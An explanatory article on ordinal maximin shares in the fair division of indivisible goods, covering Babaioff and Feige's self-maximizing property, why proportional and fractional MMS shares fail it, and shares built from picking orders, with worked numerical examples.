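# Ordinal maximin shares: fair-share rules under which truthful reporting secures the best guarantee

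## What is a fair share of goods that cannot be divided?

An ordinal maximin share is a rule that sets how much each person can claim when several people divide things they cannot cut up, such as paintings, houses or places on a course, without paying each other. Babaioff and Feige (2022) introduced these rules in *Fair Shares* and proved that a person who cares about the worst outcome such a rule permits does best by reporting her true values. Their result belongs to fair division, which economists, mathematicians and computer scientists have studied since the 1940s, and builds on the older, simpler question of what one person can reasonably claim when several people have equal rights to the same goods.

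There are m goods and n people, called agents, who all have equal claims, and no money changes hands. An allocation gives every good to exactly one agent, so it splits the goods into n bundles, some of them possibly empty. Each agent has a valuation v, which assigns a non-negative number to every bundle. The valuations here are additive, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of the values of its goods. Additivity leaves out many cases, such as a left shoe that is worth little without the right one, but Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang (2018) defend it on practical grounds in *Fair Enough*, because people find it hard to state values for combinations. On Spliddit, a public fair-division website that two of them helped to build, users divide a fixed number of points among the items.

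The most obvious fair share is an equal one. When n agents divide a set of goods M, an agent's proportional share is v(M)/n, where v(M) is the value she places on the whole set. People can always divide a cake so that each gets a proportional share, but this can be impossible with goods that cannot be divided. Suppose two heirs each value a single painting at 100. Each has a proportional share of 50, but one gets the painting and the other gets 0. *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations* (Ezra and Garbuz, 2026) points out that this can happen even when agents agree on what everything is worth. Promising only a positive fraction of the proportional share does not help, because one heir still gets 0.

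### The maximin share

A more modest claim comes from a thought experiment. Let the agent split the goods into n bundles however she likes, then let everybody else choose before her. In the worst case she ends up with the bundle she likes least, so a cautious agent makes that bundle as good as she can. Its value is her maximin share, or MMS:

MMS(v, n) = the maximum, over all splits (A₁, …, Aₙ) of the goods, of min { v(A₁), …, v(Aₙ) }

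Suppose three agents are dividing six goods, and one of them values the goods at 9, 7, 6, 4, 3 and 1. The total is 30, so her proportional share is 10. She can split the goods into three bundles worth 10 each (9+1, 7+3 and 6+4), so her MMS is at least 10. It is also at most 10, because the least valuable of three bundles cannot be worth more than their average. The same argument works for any additive valuation, so the MMS never exceeds the proportional share.

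The two numbers are equal in this example only because the goods can be split into bundles of equal value. If the best good were worth 15 instead of 9, the total would be 36 and the proportional share would be 12. The MMS would still be 10, because the agent does best to put that good in a bundle by itself, and the other five, worth 21 together, split at best into 10 and 11. For the heirs and their single painting, the MMS is 0. The MMS falls below the proportional share only by as much as the indivisibility of the goods requires. If all the agents have the same valuation, the split that defines the MMS gives each agent her MMS.

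Budish (2011) introduced the name and the definition in *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*. He wanted a realistic standard of fairness for universities that assign course places to students without letting them pay for places. Kurokawa and colleagues trace the underlying concepts to Hervé Moulin's 1990 work. In the working paper behind the 2011 article, Budish (2008) interprets the definition in two ways. One is the thought experiment above, divide-and-choose against hostile opponents. The other is what Moulin called a "thin veil of ignorance", behind which the agent knows her own preferences and the available goods but not what anyone else wants.

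Budish tests the standard on two students and four courses, which he labels a big diamond, a small diamond, a pretty rock and an ugly rock. One student values them at 70, 25, 3 and 2, the other at 52, 40, 5 and 3, and each can take at most two. When dividing the courses, both students do best to pair the big diamond with the ugly rock and the small diamond with the pretty rock, which gives them maximin shares of 28 and 45. If one student picks both her courses before the other picks any, she takes the two diamonds and leaves the other with rocks worth 5 or 8 to her. Either value is below the student's maximin share, so the standard rules out this common form of unfairness. By Budish's own account, the standard is still pessimistic. If two people divide one diamond and one rock, the one who gets the rock has received her maximin share.

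Budish's definition is for agents who rank bundles without assigning them numbers. According to *Approximation Algorithms for Computing Maximin Share Allocations* (Amanatidis, Markakis and colleagues, 2018), Sylvain Bouveret and Michel Lemaître later adapted it to numerical values. Their version is the one used here.

### Can everyone have her maximin share?

With two agents, the ancient method of cut-and-choose guarantees each agent her maximin share (MMS). The first agent splits the goods into two bundles so that the less valuable one is worth as much to her as possible. The second agent takes the bundle she prefers, and the first keeps the other. The cutter gets at least her MMS because both bundles are worth at least that much to her. The chooser does too, because additivity means that one of the bundles is worth at least half her total, which is her proportional share, and her MMS is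 no more than that. For example, a cutter who values the goods at 9, 7, 6, 4, 3 and 1 can offer 9+6 against 7+4+3+1 and get 15 whichever bundle the chooser takes.

This argument fails with three agents. The cutter can still make three bundles that all suit her, but the two choosers may both find only the same one good enough. Another split might avoid this conflict, and for some time it seemed that one always would, because several groups of researchers had run large automated searches for a counterexample and found none. Kurokawa and colleagues then proved that for every n of three or more there are additive valuations, over at most 3n + 4 goods, for which no allocation gives every agent her MMS. Their three-agent example, with twelve goods, misses by a tiny margin. Each agent has an MMS of 4,055,000, and every allocation leaves at least one agent with 4,054,999 or less.

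*A tight negative example for MMS fair allocations* (Feige, Sapir and Tauber, 2021) gives a smaller example with a wider gap, and a reader can check most of it by hand. It has three agents and nine goods, arranged in a three-by-three grid. The agents value the goods as follows, reading each row from left to right.

| Agent | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row agent | 1, 16, 23 | 26, 4, 10 | 12, 19, 9 |
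| Column agent | 1, 16, 22 | 26, 4, 9 | 13, 20, 9 |
| Third agent | 1, 15, 23 | 25, 4, 10 | 13, 20, 9 |

Every agent values the nine goods at 120 in total and can split them into three bundles worth 40 each, so every agent's MMS is 40. The row agent splits them by row, the column agent by column, and the third agent into a pair (15 and 25), a diagonal (23, 4 and 13) and the remaining four goods.

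Handing out the rows fails because the other two agents both value the top and middle rows at 39 and the bottom row at 42, so both need the bottom row. Handing out the columns fails in the same way, because the row agent and the third agent both need the last column. Under the third agent's split, the row and column agents both need the pair.

Feige and colleagues rule out all the remaining allocations at once by assigning each good the highest value that any of the three agents puts on it. These values add up to 122. If every agent got at least 40, each bundle would be worth at least 40 by these highest values, and therefore at most 42. Only the three splits already tried meet that condition, so every allocation leaves someone with 39 or less. Nine is the smallest number of goods for which this can happen, because Feige and colleagues prove that an allocation giving everyone her MMS exists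 whenever there are at most n + 5 goods.

Ezra and Garbuz give an instance with a larger gap. It has four agents and eleven goods, and every agent's MMS is 21. A computer check of all 4¹¹ allocations (about four million) confirms that some agent gets at most 20 in each one. They also show that for every sufficiently large number of agents n, there are valuations under which every allocation leaves someone below her MMS, by a fraction that shrinks only in proportion to 1/(log n)².

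This is probably not a serious problem in practice. Amanatidis and colleagues prove that when values are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, an allocation that gives every agent her MMS exists with high probability. *A Strongly Polynomial-Time 7/9-Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Share Allocations* (Huang and Zhou, 2025) shows that some allocation always gives every agent at least 7/9 of hers. But anyone who promises each agent her MMS before learning what the others want must be able to keep that promise in every case, which may be impossible with three or more agents.

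### A share as a contract

By 2022, researchers had proposed several shares, mostly one at a time. Babaioff and Feige defined a share in general as a function s that takes one agent's valuation v and the number of agents n and returns an amount s(v, n). The only two requirements are that the amount not exceed the agent's value for the best possible bundle, which for goods is the full set, and that it not change when the goods are renamed. The same function applies to every agent. It uses no information about the other agents except their number, so an agent can work out her claim alone.

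They suggest reading a share as a contract between the agent and an allocator, who may be a person or an algorithm. The agent reports a valuation, and the allocator owes her a bundle whose value, according to that report, is at least the share computed from it. Any bundle that meets this test is acceptable, and the allocator alone chooses which one she gets. The allocator has other contracts to honour and may have further aims, such as making the total value across all agents large.

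The six-good example shows how much choice this leaves the allocator. With three agents and reported values of 9, 7, 6, 4, 3 and 1, the MMS contract requires a bundle worth at least 10. No single good is worth that much, but the 9 with any other good is enough, as are 7+3, 6+4 and 6+3+1. Bundles such as 7+1 and 4+3+1 fall short. Of the 64 possible bundles, counting the empty one, 50 are acceptable. Even if the agent hopes for 9+7, the allocator can fulfill the contract by giving her 6+4.

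The worst acceptable bundle can be worth more than the share. In Babaioff and Feige's example, there are two agents and two goods, which one of the agents values at 1 and 2. Her proportional share is 3/2, but her worst acceptable bundle is the good worth 2. This cannot happen with the MMS, which is always the value of some bundle.

Babaioff and Feige call a share feasible if, whatever valuations the agents report, some allocation gives every agent an acceptable bundle. For additive valuations, the proportional share is not feasible even with two agents, as in the painting example. The MMS is feasible for two agents, by cut-and-choose, but not for three or more.

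Feasible shares exist, but the ones that are easy to satisfy are low. One such share guarantees each agent the value of her n-th best good. To satisfy it, the allocator has the agents pick one at a time. Each takes her favourite remaining good, except the last, who gets everything left. Only two goods are gone when the third agent picks, so at least one of her top three is still available. In the six-good example, this share guarantees the agent 6, while her MMS is 10.

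No feasible share can exceed the MMS. Suppose all n agents report the same valuation v. Feasibility then requires a split of the goods in which every bundle is worth at least s(v, n), and the MMS is by definition the highest value the worst bundle can have in any split. With three or more agents, every feasible share is below the MMS for some valuations.

Babaioff and Feige also want the agent to be able to read the contract, by which they mean that a computer can work out the share in a reasonable time. The MMS does badly on this requirement. Huang and Zhou note that computing it is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

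Their other requirement is that a cautious agent cannot get a better contract by misreporting her values. Such an agent judges a contract by the true value of the worst bundle it lets the allocator give her, which Babaioff and Feige call the implied guarantee. The allocator sees only her report, and uses it to determine both the amount she is owed and which bundles meet that amount. If she exaggerates the value of one good, she may raise the amount, but she also makes every bundle containing that good look better than it is, and the allocator is free to give her one of those. It is therefore hard to tell in advance whether a given lie would help or hurt her.

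## What does it mean for a share to be self-maximizing, and which familiar shares fail?

An agent can test a lie by working out the worst bundle the allocator could give her if she told it. The agent in the earlier example is one of three and values six goods at 9, 7, 6, 4, 3 and 1. If she tells the truth, the MMS contract guarantees her a bundle worth at least 10. If she reports 20 for the best good and tells the truth about the others, the best split of the reported values is 20, 7+3 and 6+4+1, so the contract still entitles her to a reported value of 10. But the allocator can now satisfy the contract with the best good alone, which is really worth only 9 to her. Reporting 0 for that good is worse. The other five goods then split into 7, 6+1 and 4+3, so the contract entitles her to only 7, and the allocator may give her just the good worth 7.

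The figures 9 and 7 are the implied guarantees of these two reports. For an agent with true valuation v who reports v′, Babaioff and Feige define the implied guarantee as

G(v′; v) = the minimum of v(S) over all bundles S with v′(S) ≥ s(v′, n)

The size of the promised amount does not show how good a report is. If an agent doubles every value she reports, her MMS also doubles, but the same bundles remain acceptable, so her implied guarantee does not change.

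For a truthful report, the implied guarantee is the lowest value among the bundles that really meet the share, or G(v) for short. A share is self-maximizing if

G(v) ≥ G(v′; v)

for every true valuation v and every report v′, whatever the goods and the number of agents. An agent who judges a contract by its worst case then has nothing to gain from a false report. Babaioff and Feige want this for the agent's sake, because she need not spend any effort searching for the best thing to say. They also want it for the allocator's sake. An allocator who receives true valuations can make sure that each agent really gets her share, and can pursue further aims, such as a high total value, with the right numbers.

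Judging by the worst case makes sense because that case can happen. Babaioff and Feige show that for any feasible share and any additive valuation v, some values for the other agents and some permitted choice by the allocator leave the agent with exactly G(v).

*The Power of Share-Based Notions in Proving Envy-Based Fairness Guarantees* (Akrami, Feige and colleagues, 2026) restates the definition in a form that is easier to use in proofs. For every true valuation v and every report v′, there must be a bundle that is acceptable under v′ and worth no more than s(v, n) under v. An agent who reports v′ cannot rule out receiving this bundle, so proving that a share is self-maximizing only requires finding one such bundle for each v and v′.

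### The n-th best good

Such a bundle is easy to find for the share that promises each agent the value of her n-th best good. Whatever she reports, each of the top n goods in her reported ranking is acceptable on its own. At most n − 1 goods are truly better than her n-th best, so at least one of those n goods is worth no more to her than what truthful reporting would have secured. In the six-good example, truthful reporting secures 6. The agent would like only the goods worth 9 and 7 to be acceptable on their own, but any report makes at least one other good acceptable too.

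The serial procedure that satisfies this share gives each agent one good in turn and the last agent all that remain. It has a stronger property, that no agent can gain by lying even if she knows everyone else's report. The procedure uses an agent's report only to give her the good she ranks highest among those left, so a truthful ranking gets her the best of them. It does not use the last agent's report.

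The allocator can fulfil the contract with other procedures. Round robin, in which agents take turns picking until the goods run out, also gives each agent at least her n-th best good, though an agent can sometimes do better by misreporting. The share is still self-maximizing, because the definition does not depend on the procedure.

The serial procedure supports a higher share than the value of the n-th best good. Every agent except the last picks when at most n − 2 goods have been taken, so she gets at least her (n − 1)-th best good. The last agent gets the remaining m − n + 1 goods. This higher share is therefore the smaller of the value of the agent's (n − 1)-th best good and the total value of her m − n + 1 least valuable goods. For the six goods and three agents, these values are 7 and 14, so the share is 7.

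This higher share is also self-maximizing. Whatever the agent reports, each of the top n − 1 goods in her reported ranking is acceptable on its own, and at least one of them is truly worth no more than her (n − 1)-th best good. Every bundle of m − n + 1 goods is also acceptable, including the one that is truly worst. She cannot exclude either by misreporting, so her implied guarantee cannot exceed the smaller of the true values of her (n − 1)-th best good and her worst bundle of m − n + 1 goods.

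But both shares are small when there are many goods. If two agents divide 100 goods of equal value, the first agent to pick gets one good, while her MMS is 50 goods. *On Truthful Mechanisms for Maximin Share Allocations* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and Markakis, 2016) shows that with m goods and n agents, where m ≥ n, the serial procedure secures each agent a fraction 1/⌊(m − n + 2)/2⌋ of her MMS, where the brackets mean rounding down. For two agents and 100 goods, this fraction is 1/50, which is what the first agent gets in the example.

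### The proportional share

The proportional share is much larger, and it already fails with three agents. In Babaioff and Feige's example, an agent truly values four goods at 5, 4, 4 and 2, so her share is 15/3 = 5. The good worth 5 is acceptable by itself, as is every pair, so her guarantee is 5. If she instead reports 4, 4, 4 and 3, her share is still 5, but no single good is acceptable. The allocator must then give her at least two goods, and the worst pair is truly worth 4 + 2 = 6, so misreporting raises her guarantee from 5 to 6.

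She gained by moving a point from her best good to her worst, not by claiming a larger amount. The move pushed the best good just below the threshold without making any other single good acceptable. Before that, she was hurt because one bundle met the threshold exactly and the next bundle up happened to be much better.

The same kind of misreport works for any number of agents n that is three or more. Suppose there are n large goods worth (n − 1)/n each and two small goods worth 1/2 each. The total is n, so the proportional share is 1, and the two small goods together are also worth 1. If the agent reports 1/4 for each small good and (2n − 1)/(2n) for each large one, the share is still 1, but the reported value of the two small goods is now below it. Every acceptable bundle then contains a large good and at least one other good, so its true value is at least (n − 1)/n + 1/2. This bound is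 7/6 with three agents and approaches 3/2 as n grows, so the lie can raise her guarantee by almost half.

Babaioff and Feige use this construction to show that the truncated proportional share (TPS) is not self-maximizing either. The TPS counts any good worth more than the share as worth only the share, then divides the total by n. It is never below the MMS or above the proportional share. In both examples above, no good is worth more than the share, before or after the lie, so the TPS equals the proportional share and fails for the same reason.

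With two agents, the proportional share is self-maximizing. Let B be the least valuable bundle truly worth at least half the total, so a truthful report guarantees the agent B's value. Whatever the agent reports, either B or the rest of the goods has at least half the reported total and is therefore acceptable. The rest is truly worth at most half, so neither is worth more than B, and misreporting can't improve the guarantee. This argument needs a split in which no part is worth more than the truthful guarantee. With three agents, there may be no such split. If the goods are worth 5, 4, 4 and 2, the guarantee is 5 and the total is 15, so each of the three parts would have to be worth exactly 5, which is impossible.

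The case of two agents also shows a small difference between the two versions of the definition. For the earlier pair of goods worth 1 and 2, the truthful guarantee is above the proportional share. Even the truthful report therefore fails the version by Akrami and colleagues, which compares what a lie guarantees with the share itself. The proportional share satisfies Babaioff and Feige's version, which compares what a lie guarantees with the truthful guarantee. For the MMS, the two versions agree.

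### Why the maximin share succeeds

Suppose an agent with true valuation v reports v′ under an MMS contract. By definition, some split of the goods into n bundles gives every bundle a reported value of at least MMS(v′, n), so all n of these bundles are acceptable. Now value the same split by v. Its worst bundle is worth at most MMS(v, n), because MMS(v, n) is the best that any split can do for its worst bundle. The allocator may give the agent that bundle, so

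G(v′; v) ≤ MMS(v, n) = G(v)

and the lie has gained her nothing.

In the opening example, the agent reported a value of 20 for an item worth 9, which led to the split 20, 7+3 and 6+4+1. The three bundles are really worth 9, 10 and 11 to the agent, who may end up with the one worth 9.

The proof never adds up the values of goods, so it also works for someone who values a left shoe only together with the right one. Babaioff and Feige therefore state the result for every class of valuations. The proof does depend on the MMS allowing every possible split, because the split that looks best under a false report was then also available to the agent when she told the truth, and it was no better than the one she had. An ordinal maximin share that allows fewer splits needs a different proof, because a false ranking can turn a permitted split of the positions into a split of the goods that the true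 ranking would not have allowed.

### Why a fraction of it fails

The allocator cannot always give every agent their MMS, so the usual remedy is to promise a fixed fraction of it, such as Huang and Zhou's 7/9. Although the MMS itself is self-maximizing, Babaioff and Feige prove that for every ρ strictly between 0 and 1, and for every number of agents from two upwards, ρ × MMS is not.

Suppose two agents are each promised 3/4 of their MMS. One agent values three goods at 1, 3/4 and 1/4. She can split them into two bundles worth 1 each, so her MMS is 1 and she is promised 3/4. The middle good alone meets that promise, so reporting truthfully guarantees her only 3/4. If she instead reports 1, 1/2 and 1/2, her MMS and the promise stay the same, but neither of the smaller goods is enough alone. The allocator must then give her the best good or both of the others, and either option is worth 1 by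 her true values.

The same values work for any fraction ρ above one half, with ρ and 1 − ρ in place of 3/4 and 1/4. For a fraction below one half, the same two goods work, but the agent has to lie in the other direction. For example, if she is promised 1/4 of the MMS, the good worth 1/4 is acceptable alone. If she reports that good at 1/8 and the middle good at 7/8, the smaller good alone becomes unacceptable, and the worst she can get is the middle good.

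At exactly one half, the two smaller goods would be worth 1/2 each. Reporting a higher value for one and a lower value for the other would not help, because the good reported higher would still be acceptable and its true value is no greater than the other's. Babaioff and Feige therefore use four goods.

| Fraction of the MMS promised | True values | False report | Guarantee from the truth | Guarantee from the lie |
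|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 1, 3/4, 1/4 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 3/4, 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 7/8, 7/8, 1/8, 1/8 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1/4 | 1, 3/4, 1/4 | 1, 7/8, 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The examples extend to more than two agents if we add one good worth 1 for each extra agent and the agent reports those goods truthfully. The MMS remains 1, and the same lies still improve the agent's guarantee.

Part of the proof for the full MMS still holds when the threshold is lowered to a fraction ρ of the MMS. Every bundle of the reported optimal split remains acceptable, so no lie can raise the guarantee above the agent's true MMS. But the truth now secures only ρ times that amount, or slightly more, so a lie may do better. This is because a truthful report can now make bundles acceptable that belong to no optimal split, such as the good worth 3/4 without its partner. The agent who reports 1, 1/2 and 1/2 only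 moves value between two goods that the optimal split puts in the same bundle. The split and the threshold stay the same, but the good worth 3/4 is no longer acceptable on its own.

This also limits what an agent can gain by lying. Her guarantee can rise by a factor of at most 1/ρ, so if she is promised 7/9 of her MMS, the most she can gain is a factor of 9/7, or about 29 per cent. An agent who values three goods at 1, 7/9 and 2/9 reaches that limit, again by reporting 1, 1/2 and 1/2. The theorem that some allocation gives everyone 7/9 of her MMS still holds. The problem arises only when the allocator computes the MMS from the agents' reports.

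An algorithm could also set the promise. Jugal Garg and Setareh Taki have a fast algorithm that gives every agent at least 3/4 of her MMS. An allocator could run it on n imaginary agents who all have the reported valuation, and promise the real agent the value of the worst resulting bundle. Babaioff and Feige show with a two-agent example that this share isn't self-maximizing either. One agent truly values four goods at 9, 5, 5 and 1. If she reports truthfully, the good worth 9 is acceptable by itself, so she is guaranteed at most 9. If she reports 6, 5, 5 and 4 instead, the promise is 10, and every bundle with a reported value of at least 10 is also truly worth at least 10 to her.

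### Three conditions that every self-maximizing share meets

Babaioff and Feige prove three properties that every self-maximizing share must have, so a share that lacks any of them can be ruled out without checking every possible lie. All three concern the truthful guarantee G(v), which can behave quite differently from the promised amount s(v, n). The proofs all use the idea that if G is too much higher for one valuation than for a related one, an agent with the second valuation can get a better guarantee by reporting the first.

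**Scale invariance.** Under a self-maximizing share, if an agent's values are all multiplied by a positive number c, her guarantee is also multiplied by c, so G(cv) = c × G(v). If G(cv) were larger than c × G(v), an agent with valuation v could improve her guarantee by reporting cv. Every bundle acceptable under that report has a reported value of at least G(cv), so its true value is at least G(cv)/c, which is more than G(v). If G(cv) were smaller than c × G(v), an agent with valuation cv could gain in the same way by reporting v.

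A rule that guarantees the MMS up to a ceiling of 10 breaks this condition. Suppose three agents divide six goods that one of them values at 18, 14, 12, 8, 6 and 2. Her MMS is 20, but the rule guarantees her only 10, which the goods worth 8 and 2 satisfy. If she halves all her reported values, the guarantee is still 10 in the new units, so every acceptable bundle has a true value of at least 20. A scale-invariant share gives her the same guarantee whether a website asks its users to divide 100 points or 1,000.

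A self-maximizing share is **monotone**, meaning that an agent's guarantee never falls when she values some bundles more and none less. Formally, if v(S) ≥ v′(S) for every bundle S, then G(v) ≥ G(v′). If G(v′) were larger, an agent with valuation v could report v′, and every acceptable bundle S would satisfy v(S) ≥ v′(S) ≥ G(v′) > G(v). Misreporting would then guarantee her more than G(v), which a self-maximizing share rules out.

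Every self-maximizing share is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that if v and v′ differ by at most δ on every bundle, then G(v) and G(v′) differ by at most δ. If G(v′) were larger than G(v) + δ, an agent with valuation v could report v′, and every acceptable bundle would truly be worth at least G(v′) − δ, which is more than G(v). Self-maximization rules this out. Exchanging v and v′ gives the bound in the other direction. The guarantee is therefore continuous in the agent's values.

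This last property matters to honest agents too, since few people know exactly what a painting is worth to them. Suppose an agent misjudges the value of each bundle by at most δ and reports her mistaken valuation v′. Each acceptable bundle is truly worth at least G(v′) − δ, and G(v′) is at least G(v) − δ, so her mistake lowers her guarantee by at most 2δ.

A fractional MMS gives no such protection. Suppose the share is 3/4 of the MMS and the middle good in the example falls from 0.75 to 0.74, so that the three goods are worth 1, 0.74 and 0.25. The MMS is now 0.99 and the share is 0.7425, so the middle good alone is no longer acceptable. The guarantee jumps from 0.75 to 0.99 because a good has become slightly *less* valuable, which violates both monotonicity and the 1-Lipschitz property. If an agent with these values innocently rounds 0.74 up to 0.75, the middle good becomes acceptable again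 and her worst case falls from 0.99 to 0.74.

The proportional share jumps in the same way. With goods worth 5, 4, 4 and 2, lowering the value of the best good to 4.9 raises the guarantee from 5 to 6. The MMS has no such jumps. If every bundle's value changes by at most δ, the value of the worst bundle in each split changes by at most δ, and so does the highest of these worst values.

The promised amount is easy to confuse with the guarantee here. Akrami and colleagues describe 2/3 of the MMS as monotone but not continuous. The promised amount is both monotone and continuous, because it is the MMS multiplied by a constant, but the guarantee is neither.

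*Share-Based Fairness for Arbitrary Entitlements*, a later paper by Babaioff and Feige (2024), treats these conditions as marks of a sensible share in their own right. It extends the theory to agents with unequal claims and proves limits on how well one feasible share can match all the others. Such a limit would mean little if it depended on contrived comparison shares, so Babaioff and Feige use ones that are self-maximizing, and hence also monotone and continuous.

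The minimum EFX share, which has nothing to do with averages or fractions, also fails the conditions. It comes from research on envy, and EFX stands for "envy-free up to any good". With two agents, a bundle passes the EFX test if the agent would not prefer the other goods once any one of them is removed. Her minimum EFX share is the value of the least valuable bundle that passes. Akrami and colleagues consider an agent who values five goods at 4, 3, 3, 3 and 1. The least valuable bundle that passes is 4+3, so her share is 7. If the first good is worth 5 instead of 4, the bundle 5+1 passes, because the other three goods are worth 9 and removing any one of them leaves 6. Her share falls to 6 even though she values the goods more. An agent whose true values are 5, 3, 3, 3 and 1 can therefore raise her guarantee from 6 to 7 by reporting 4 for her favourite.

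## What exactly is ordinal about an ordinal maximin share?

With three or more agents, the allocator cannot always give everyone her maximin share (MMS), and promising a fixed fraction of it gives agents a reason to lie. Babaioff and Feige instead lower the promise by limiting which splits of the goods count. An agent's MMS is the highest value she can secure for the worst bundle when she may choose any split. Her ordinal maximin share is the highest value she can secure when she may choose from only some of the splits, so it is never larger than her MMS and is still the value of an actual bundle in one of those splits.

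Renaming the goods must not change a share, so the rule must specify which splits count without naming particular goods. For example, it can require that the agent's best good go with her worst, whichever goods those are, but not that the painting go with the clock. Each permitted split therefore divides positions in the agent's ranking, which is what makes the share ordinal.

### How to compute the share

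Suppose there are m goods and n agents. Position 1 belongs to the good an agent values most and position m to the one she values least. A partition of the positions puts each of them into exactly one of n parts, some of which may be empty. Before seeing any valuation, the designer of the share draws up a list of partitions for each number of goods. An agent with an additive valuation v then finds her share in four steps:

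1. She sorts the goods from most to least valuable.
2. She turns each partition on the list into a split of the goods, replacing every position with the good that holds it.
3. She scores each split by the value of its worst bundle.
4. She takes the highest score.

In symbols, if F is the list for m goods and n agents, the share is

s(v, n) = the maximum, over all partitions (B₁, …, Bₙ) in F, of min { v(B₁), …, v(Bₙ) }

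where v(Bⱼ) is the total value of the goods whose positions are in Bⱼ. If two goods tie, she may put either one first, since exchanging goods of equal value leaves every score as it was.

The agent in our example is again one of three and values six goods at 9, 7, 6, 4, 3 and 1. If the list contains only the partition (1,4), (2,5), (3,6), her bundles are worth 9+4=13, 7+3=10 and 6+1=7, so her share is 7. If it contains only (1,6), (2,5), (3,4), her bundles are worth 9+1, 7+3 and 6+4, so her share is 10. If it contains both, her share is still 10, the better of the two scores. If it contains every partition, her share is by definition the MMS, which is also 10. Adding partitions to a list can never lower the share or raise it above the MMS.

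Taking the highest score matters as much as fixing the list, and the share based on Garg and Taki's algorithm fails because it omits this step. For the false report of 6, 5, 5 and 4, the algorithm puts positions 1 and 4 in one bundle and positions 2 and 3 in the other, each worth 10. The same partition would also give two bundles worth 10 under the true values of 9, 5, 5 and 1 (9+1 and 5+5), but the algorithm produces a worse split for those values. An ordinal maximin share with that partition on its list would guarantee her 10 under either report.

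### Picking orders

One way to write a list is to start from a picking order, a fixed sequence such as 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1 that sets which agent chooses a good at each step. Such a sequence can be written without knowing what the agents want. Feige and Huang (2022), in *On picking sequences for chores*, mention two in use, one in an Israeli housing programme where eligible people choose homes in a largely random order, and the other in the draft where American basketball teams choose new players.

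The step numbers become positions in a ranking. In the order 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1, agent 1 picks at steps 1 and 6, agent 2 at steps 2 and 5, and agent 3 at steps 3 and 4. The list for this picking order therefore contains only the partition (1,6), (2,5), (3,4).

This translation works because a picker's worst case is that all the other agents rank the goods as she does. If each agent then takes the best good left, the good taken at step j is the j-th best. *When agents choose bundles autonomously* (2026) uses the fact that if all agents in a round robin follow one master ranking, the resulting bundles are the same whatever values lie behind it. If the other agents have different tastes, a picker does at least as well, because at step j at least one of her top j goods is still available. Feige and Huang add that, with additive values, a cautious picker can do no better than to take her favourite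 remaining good at every turn.

Babaioff and Feige define the picking-order share as the lowest value that any place in the order guarantees, because an agent who does not know her place must plan for the worst one. For additive valuations, this share is the value of the worst bundle in the single partition. The allocator can always give every agent at least this share by running the picking order, since each agent gets at least what her place guarantees.

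Round robin gives the best-known example. Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016), in *Fair Public Decision Making*, introduced the round-robin share, which is what an agent receives if she picks last in every round and the others take the goods she likes best. She then gets the goods in positions n, 2n, 3n and so on:

round-robin share = v(eₙ) + v(e₂ₙ) + … + v(eₚₙ)

where eⱼ is her j-th best good and p is m/n rounded down. For the six goods and three agents, this is 6 + 1 = 7.

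Conitzer and colleagues study a wider problem, in which a group decides several issues at once, such as a couple choosing a restaurant and a film. Dividing goods is the special case in which each issue is who gets a particular good. They also propose a weaker standard, the pessimistic proportional share, which guarantees an agent only the value of her p least valuable goods. It too is an ordinal maximin share. With six goods and three agents, it comes from the partition (1,2), (3,4), (5,6), whose last part is always the worst.

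Other researchers have also based fairness standards on picking orders. *Comparing the Fairness of Recursively Balanced Picking Sequences* (2025) credits Gourvès and colleagues with criteria of this kind. Babaioff and Feige allow any order, and the choice of order can make a large difference. The table shows the shares of two agents, each dividing six goods with two others.

| Picking order | Partition of positions | Share for values 9, 7, 6, 4, 3, 1 | Share for values 20, 11, 9, 8, 7, 5 |
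|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 (round robin) | (1,4), (2,5), (3,6) | 7 | 14 |
| 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1 | (1,6), (2,5), (3,4) | 10 | 17 |
| 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | (1), (2,3), (4,5,6) | 8 | 20 |
| 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 (serial procedure) | (1), (2), (3,4,5,6) | 7 | 11 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | (1,2), (3,4), (5,6) | 4 | 12 |

The agents' maximin shares are 10 and 20. Each agent gets her MMS from one of these orders, but no order in the table gives it to both. Babaioff and Feige prove that every additive valuation has some picking order whose share equals the MMS. Such an order comes from a split that achieves the MMS. Each bundle is assigned to one agent, who picks at the steps that match the positions of the bundle's items.

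The same construction turns any partition of positions into a picking order. An ordinal maximin share is therefore the best of the picking-order shares on its list. This helps explain why the allocator can always deliver the share of one picking order but sometimes cannot deliver the MMS. When the list has several orders, agents with different values may base their claims on different orders, and a single set of goods may not satisfy them all.

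### What the ranking does and what the numbers do

Despite its name, an ordinal maximin share depends on how much more an agent values one good than another. The two agents in the table rank the six goods in the same order, but their shares can come from different partitions. Suppose the list contains the two partitions (1,6), (2,5), (3,4) and (1), (2,3), (4,5,6). For the agent with values 9, 7, 6, 4, 3 and 1, these score 10 and 8, so her share comes from the first partition. The agent with values 20, 11, 9, 8, 7 and 5 gets her share from the second, because the scores are 17 and 20.

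The designer fixes the list in advance, and the agent's ranking determines which goods go together in each partition. Her values then determine the score of each partition, which partition is best and how much she can claim.

The values still matter even when the list has only one partition. Under the round-robin share, the agent with values 9, 7, 6, 4, 3 and 1 can claim 7, so the allocator may give her only her second-best good. The other agent can claim 14, but her second-best good is worth only 11 to her, so the allocator must give her more. An allocator who runs round robin needs only the agents' rankings of the goods, because these determine the outcome of any picking sequence, as *Revisiting the Fairness of Pure Nash Equilibria of Round-Robin* (2026) notes. If he divides the goods another way, he needs the values to check that each agent gets at least her share.

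The MMS is itself an ordinal maximin share, the one whose list contains every partition. Sorting the goods makes no difference for that list, because it allows every split of the goods however the agent ranks them. This is why the proof that the MMS is self-maximizing didn't need a ranking. Babaioff and Feige define the other ordinal maximin shares for additive valuations only.

A much shorter list can sometimes produce the same share. With two agents and four goods, there are seven ways to split the positions into two non-empty parts, but only (1), (2,3,4) and (1,4), (2,3) are needed to compute the MMS. Only the first of these can score higher than the second, and it can do so when the best good is worth a great deal. For an agent with values 9, 6, 5 and 1, the second split scores 10 and the first scores 9. For an agent with values 9, 4, 3 and 1, the first scores 8 and the second scores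 7.

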